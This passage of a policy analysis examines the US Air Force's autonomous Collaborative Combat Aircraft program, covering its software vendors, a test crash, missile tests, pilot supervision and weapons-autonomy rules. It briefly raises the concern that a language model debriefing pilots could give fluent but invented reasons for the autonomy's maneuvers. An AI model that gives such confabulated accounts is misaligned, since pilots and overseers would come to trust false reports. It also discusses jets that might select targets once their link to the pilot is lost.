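The February pairings put Hivemind on the FQ-44A and Sidekick on the FQ-42A, but the Air Force plans to choose one primary provider for a batch that includes both aircraft. Shield AI would have to show that Hivemind works as well on the FQ-42A, and Collins would have to show that Sidekick works as well on the FQ-44A. Anduril may have the hardest task, because it would need help from General Atomics, its direct competitor in aircraft, to put Lattice on the FQ-42A.

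### Shield AI's own jet

Shield AI also has a conflict of interest. In October 2025 it unveiled the X-BAT, an autonomous fighter jet that Hivemind will fly, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, its largest advantage over Anduril as a software supplier was arguably that it had no fighter to sell. It still argues that Hivemind should run across the Air Force's CCAs "rather than being tied to a single aircraft platform". That position is reasonable for a company with software on so many types of aircraft, but aircraft makers that work with Shield AI may now be helping a future competitor.

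The X-BAT does not compete with either jet in Increment 1, because the Air Force does not intend to reopen that batch to other aircraft makers, but later batches are open. The Air Force gave nine companies early design contracts for Increment 2 in December 2025 (Breaking Defense, *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). Up to six designs could go forward, and the current phase could finish by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman effort*). An aircraft maker that expects to compete against the X-BAT later has a reason to tell Shield AI no more about its jet than the contract requires.

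Shield AI could also shift its best engineers to the X-BAT, where a sale would bring in money for both the aircraft and the software, and leave CCA customers waiting. The June contract limits this risk to some degree, since neglecting Hivemind would lead to poor feedback and a smaller fee. The X-BAT also benefits the Air Force, because Shield AI can eventually test new software on its own jet without asking another company for flight time, and has a better chance of staying in business if it loses in 2027.

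### How far A-GRA answers the concern

The Air Force requires every company in the pool to comply with A-GRA continuously. This helps with the conflict at Anduril, because giving Lattice a private connection to the FQ-44A would break a government standard, and Air Force engineers could look for such a connection.

However, a message standard does not determine how flight time and engineers are divided, or remove the advantage Anduril's employees have from already knowing the FQ-44A. Two autonomy programs may be able to request the same turn, but the team at the same company as the aircraft's designers will probably know better how the jet responds near its limits.

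The license fee could make the problem worse. If the way Anduril installed Hivemind on the FQ-44A caused a delay, pilots might report that Hivemind handles poorly, and Shield AI could lose part of its fee for a fault it did not create. To treat the vendors fairly, the Air Force would have to find the source of a complaint before deciding what to pay.

The Air Force could use its two aircraft to do that well, by flying all three products on both jets with the same tasks. If Hivemind did well on the FQ-42A and poorly on the FQ-44A, while Lattice did well on both, Hivemind's integration at Anduril would deserve a closer look. A-GRA makes such a comparison affordable, which may be its most useful contribution here. The Air Force has not published a plan for one.

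### The YFQ-42A crash

A YFQ-42A crashed on April 6, 2026, just after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns. The crash destroyed the aircraft, but nobody was hurt. The Air Force paused YFQ-42A flights until May 21 for a safety review.

The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes after a joint review with the Air Force. General Atomics did not explain how the error brought the jet down, but both figures affect how an aircraft handles. A heavier aircraft responds more slowly to the same control-surface movement, and one balanced too far back can pitch up more sharply than expected.

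The autopilot was new. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the company had designed it for hard maneuvers, which its long-endurance drones do not perform, and had flown it only about 43 times. The company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 times. Trimble describes the new one as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. Software of this type generally starts with the desired motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that would produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the control movements will be wrong too.

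The fault was therefore in the platform autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that this autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy that Collins and Shield AI are developing. General Atomics did not say whether Sidekick was aboard, but the cause it reported does not involve mission software. Hivemind was assigned to the YFQ-44A, and nothing in the findings reflects on Shield AI.

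Helfrich said the crash played no part in the June aircraft awards. He also argued that the response supported the Air Force's choice to accept more risk in testing so that it faces less in operations. That is a fair argument for an uncrewed aircraft, provided that the faults appear in testing. Another weight and balance error could occur as the jets begin to carry and release different weapons, since each release changes the aircraft's weight and balance in flight.

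The pause also affected the software vendors, because each depended on one aircraft maker for its CCA flights. Collins lost about six weeks of flying on the YFQ-42A, although ground testing continued. Anduril's YFQ-44A kept flying, and ordinary airmen ran sorties from Edwards in the same week as the crash. Shield AI had faced a similar delay in 2025, when Anduril missed its summer target for the YFQ-44A's first flight because the aircraft's software needed more work. Shield AI could not fly Hivemind on the jet until it first flew that October, about two months after the YFQ-42A.

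## What human pilots and commanders still decide

Software from whichever company the Air Force chooses in 2027 will direct uncrewed, armed jets. A CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Software would still make most of the decisions that lead up to a shot, including some that shape what the operator knows when approving it.

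### One patrol, from order to missile

The following illustrative mission combines elements of several separate tests. An F-22 pilot is flying with one CCA and expects to meet enemy fighters. Before takeoff, commanders set the rules of engagement, which specify when aircrews may use force.

The pilot first assigns a patrol, probably on a tablet in the cockpit. The Air Force's 2026 budget request included $12.2 million for 142 tablets and their cabling, almost enough for every combat-ready F-22, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. In a February 2026 demonstration, an F-22 sent patrol and threat-engagement tasks through a pilot interface to an MQ-20 standing in for a CCA, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*. The full list of orders a pilot will be able to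 give a production CCA is not public.

The mission autonomy then chooses the route, altitude and timing, and the platform autonomy flies them. The pilot makes these choices only if something looks wrong. The tablet presumably shows the CCA's location, fuel level and data link status, but the Air Force has not published the production display.

When a sensor on the CCA detects an aircraft 50 miles away, software turns the sensor's returns into a track, a running estimate of the aircraft's position, speed and heading. A person or the software then has to decide whether the track is hostile. The pilot can't identify the aircraft by eye at that distance, so the decision depends on a symbol on a screen and whatever other aircraft and ground controllers report. It is not public whether the mission autonomy may label a track hostile by itself, or how it would show the pilot that a label was uncertain.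 A pilot who controls the weapon could still approve an attack on an airliner wrongly labeled hostile.

If the track is hostile and the rules of engagement allow it, the pilot decides whether to attack. The software can then handle the maneuvering and timing. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programs, said in the Air Force's announcement that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

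The Air Force has not described those parameters. They might be one track that the pilot selected, or they might be a block of airspace and a time limit, in which case the software would choose what to shoot at. It is also unknown how long an approval lasts and whether the pilot can cancel it at the last moment. After launch, an AIM-120, the US military's main medium-range air-to-air missile, steers itself with its own radar through the last part of its flight, as it does when a fighter pilot fires it.

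### Which software flew the tests

The Air Force announced the first missile shot from a CCA on July 15, 2026. A YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and fired an AIM-120 at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Before the shot, engineers tested the jet's handling with inert missiles aboard, then confirmed in simulation that an operator's commands reached the weapon correctly.

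In a statement quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), Anduril executive Mark Shushnar said "our Lattice software" received a target track, an operator then told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. Anduril sells several products under the Lattice name, so his statement does not prove that Lattice for Mission Autonomy made the tactical choices, though that is the natural reading. Shushnar did not mention Hivemind, and the test is not evidence of how Shield AI's software handles a weapon.

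The shot showed that an operator beyond line of sight could order a CCA to fire and that the jet could launch the missile. But a digital target cannot dodge or turn out to be something else, and one planned shot puts little pressure on the person approving it. Trevithick notes that Turkish and Australian drones had both fired at physical target aircraft in December 2025. The Australian drone, Boeing's MQ-28, hit its target with an AIM-120.

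In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives", which the CCA's software carried out through maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both CCA designs during the summer without controlling them.

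It is unclear whose mission autonomy flew that day. The YFQ-44A has run both Hivemind and Lattice, once on the same flight, so the aircraft alone does not identify the software. Anduril announced the test jointly with the Air Force (曾俋理, 2026, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*), but as the jet's builder it would have had reason to do so with either product aboard.

This flight is easy to confuse with one on October 21, 2025, when an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The earlier flight tested the cockpit equipment and the link. The 2026 flight used an actual CCA, though only one. Later that month Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation, as Stassis reported, but a pilot directing a group in combat would have far more to watch than the F-22 pilot did.

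### From flying to directing

Some in the industry have doubts about the tablet. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, tried one in a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about a second aircraft. The F-22 has a single seat, so its pilot would have to fly and use the tablet alone. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, told TWZ and other reporters in 2024 that a tablet might be the quickest way to start experimenting but "may not be the end state."

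Better autonomy would ease the problem by letting the pilot give fewer, broader orders. Pilots seem to want this once they get used to it. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) quotes Helfrich as saying that when the Air Force first brought pilots in, they wanted "every bit of information" and control over every small thing the CCA did, but that as they grew more comfortable, their response became "Nah, I don't need to see that."

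Helfrich described this as pilots overcoming their reservations, and he may be right. A flight lead doesn't monitor a human wingman's throttle, and a pilot who stops watching the CCA's every turn has more attention left for the enemy. But a pilot who has stopped checking could say the same thing. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on how people use automation found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for an operator's attention, and a fighter pilot in combat has many such tasks. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

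Pilots' comfort with the software is therefore poor evidence that their trust is justified. A better test would measure whether they watch the software more closely when it is less reliable. In a simulator, instructors could occasionally have the software mislabel a friendly aircraft or drift out of its assigned area, then record how often pilots noticed and how long they took. If pilots asked for less information and still caught the errors, the lower workload would be a real gain. If they caught fewer, the Air Force would need to put some of that information back on the screen, even if pilots disliked it. Helfrich gave no figures of this kind.

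Pilots' feedback affects how much of the license fee a company receives, and pilots may well prefer software that interrupts them less. Competition between vendors could therefore discourage alerts that are usually unnecessary but may occasionally prevent a bad shot.

The Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force set up at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how to use CCAs, is best placed to study this. It became a squadron-sized formation in June 2025. Its commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that by February 2026 it had "a bunch of whiteboard ideas" and was waiting for aircraft. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, said officials would watch how the human aviators responded, how the CCAs performed, and how each change to the mission autonomy affected both.

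The unit led its first exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards in April 2026. Its airmen needed days of training, rather than weeks, to learn to prepare the jet for another sortie, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. A central aim was to test whether the jet suited the Air Force's plan to scatter aircraft and people among small bases. That is useful for a war in the Pacific, but it reveals little about how pilots supervise the software in a fight. It is also unclear which vendor's mission autonomy the airmen used. The unit also took part in the October F-22 flight, 曾俋理 reported.

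Jensen wants pilots to be able to debrief the software after a flight, as they debrief one another. He described asking a large language model what the autonomy did at a certain time and place and getting "the reasons why it did it."

The answers would be very useful if they were true, but a language model can produce a sensible explanation for almost any maneuver, including one caused by a sensor fault. If the software followed a hand-written rule, the model could look up the rule and the data that triggered it. If the tactic came from reinforcement learning, as some of Hivemind's may, there might be no stated reason, and the model would have to infer one from recorded data. Engineers could test that inference by changing the supposed cause in a simulator and checking whether the jet behaved differently. Without such checks, a fluent debrief could make pilots trust the software more than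 they should.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline fell in early September, during a debate in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for AI in military operations (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

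The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that their commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, as well as training and tactics suited to the system.

This allows a commander to exercise judgment before a weapon fires, by deciding to send it into a particular area for a limited time, knowing what it will attack there. It does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way.

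The directive defines three categories of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further human action. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with the phrase "human in the loop" and the supervised one with "human on the loop". Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive does not ban them.

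A CCA could move among these categories during a single flight, depending on its orders. In the July test, as Anduril described it, an operator chose the target, which makes the jet semi-autonomous. If a pilot instead ordered it to attack any hostile aircraft entering an area in the next ten minutes, the CCA would select targets under supervision, or without supervision if the link failed.

The Air Force's promise about CCAs is therefore stricter than the directive, but also easier to change. The Air Force could relax its own policy and still comply with 3000.09 if it obtained the required approvals. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the directive in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it did not cover early science and technology work, the stage CCAs were at then.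 They have since gone into production.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. It also criticized a change from "shall" to "will", which it read as weakening a legal obligation. The US government has defended the flexible wording in United Nations talks, arguing that the right degree of human involvement varies with the weapon and the setting, and that manual control does not always produce the most careful use of force. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles, for example, may have no time to approve each interception.

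That is a good reason to avoid one rule for every weapon, but a weaker reason to leave the level undefined for a particular one. The Air Force could specify what a CCA operator must know before approving a shot, and how recent that information must be, without restricting a ship's crew.

Some members of Congress want to complete the definition for all such weapons. A Senate panel approved rules in 2026 that would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, which is close to what Jensen wants for debriefs. Separate bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. Either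 standard would be hard to meet if a pilot lost contact with a CCA.

### When the link goes dark

Shield AI makes two promises that are hard to combine when the datalink fails, because nobody can supervise an aircraft they cannot reach. Its June 2026 announcement described several aircraft working together "under human supervision". Shield AI's Bradley wrote that Hivemind understands a commander's intent and acts on it where "the datalink goes dark".

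The promises are compatible if Hivemind keeps flying after it loses contact but does not start new attacks. It could avoid threats, stay with the other jets, continue collecting sensor data and go home. Alternatively, it could finish an attack on a target the pilot had already selected. The most permissive arrangement would let it pick a new target within limits the pilot had set earlier. Neither Shield AI's announcement nor Bradley's essay explains which of these the company intends for a CCA.

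Speaking generally about US weapons, Shield AI co-founder Brandon Tseng told TechCrunch in 2024 that they would never be fully autonomous, meaning that an AI would make the final decision to kill, and that "no one wants that." A few days later, Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey was more skeptical of a firm line. He pointed out that a landmine cannot tell a school bus from a tank, so banning smarter weapons is not obviously the more moral choice. His comparison is fair for mines, but a CCA would more often replace a trained pilot's decision, which is a harder standard to beat.

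The original 2012 directive barred an uncrewed aircraft carrying semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging targets after losing communications, unless an authorized human had already selected them. A similar rule would let a CCA complete an attack in progress but not start another. It would still leave a difficult case in which the pilot approves a shot, the link drops, and 40 seconds later the target turns for home or an airliner crosses behind it, making the approval out of date.

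The Air Force's statement that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times" does not resolve this. Taken literally, it cannot be true when jamming has cut the link to the jet. It could be true if command includes instructions given before the link failed, but then it would allow almost any degree of autonomy.

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and on those that target people. For the rest, it recommended restrictions on targets, area and duration, with a human able to intervene in time. A CCA would fit within those restrictions more easily when fighting military jets over open ocean than when striking ground targets near a town. In either case, a human could no longer intervene if the aircraft lost its communications link.

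Fighter pilots already give up some control every time they fire a missile that guides itself, but that missile flies for only a minute or two toward something the pilot chose. The comparison with an autonomous jet is limited because the jet can patrol for far longer and encounter aircraft nobody anticipated.

The military argument for giving CCAs more freedom is stronger. If they always hold fire when they lose contact, an enemy can disarm them by jamming, which costs much less than shooting them down. An F-22 pilot counting on two CCAs could be left fighting alone. The Air Force bought CCAs largely to avoid being outnumbered, so in a long war it would face constant pressure to let them shoot without a link.

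The Air Force can reduce that pressure by making the links harder to jam, or by letting any nearby crewed aircraft take over a CCA whose own pilot has lost contact with it. It could also allow an approved attack to continue for a short, fixed time. Publishing the exact limits would help an enemy plan around them, but the Air Force could still state publicly whether a CCA may ever choose a new target after losing contact.
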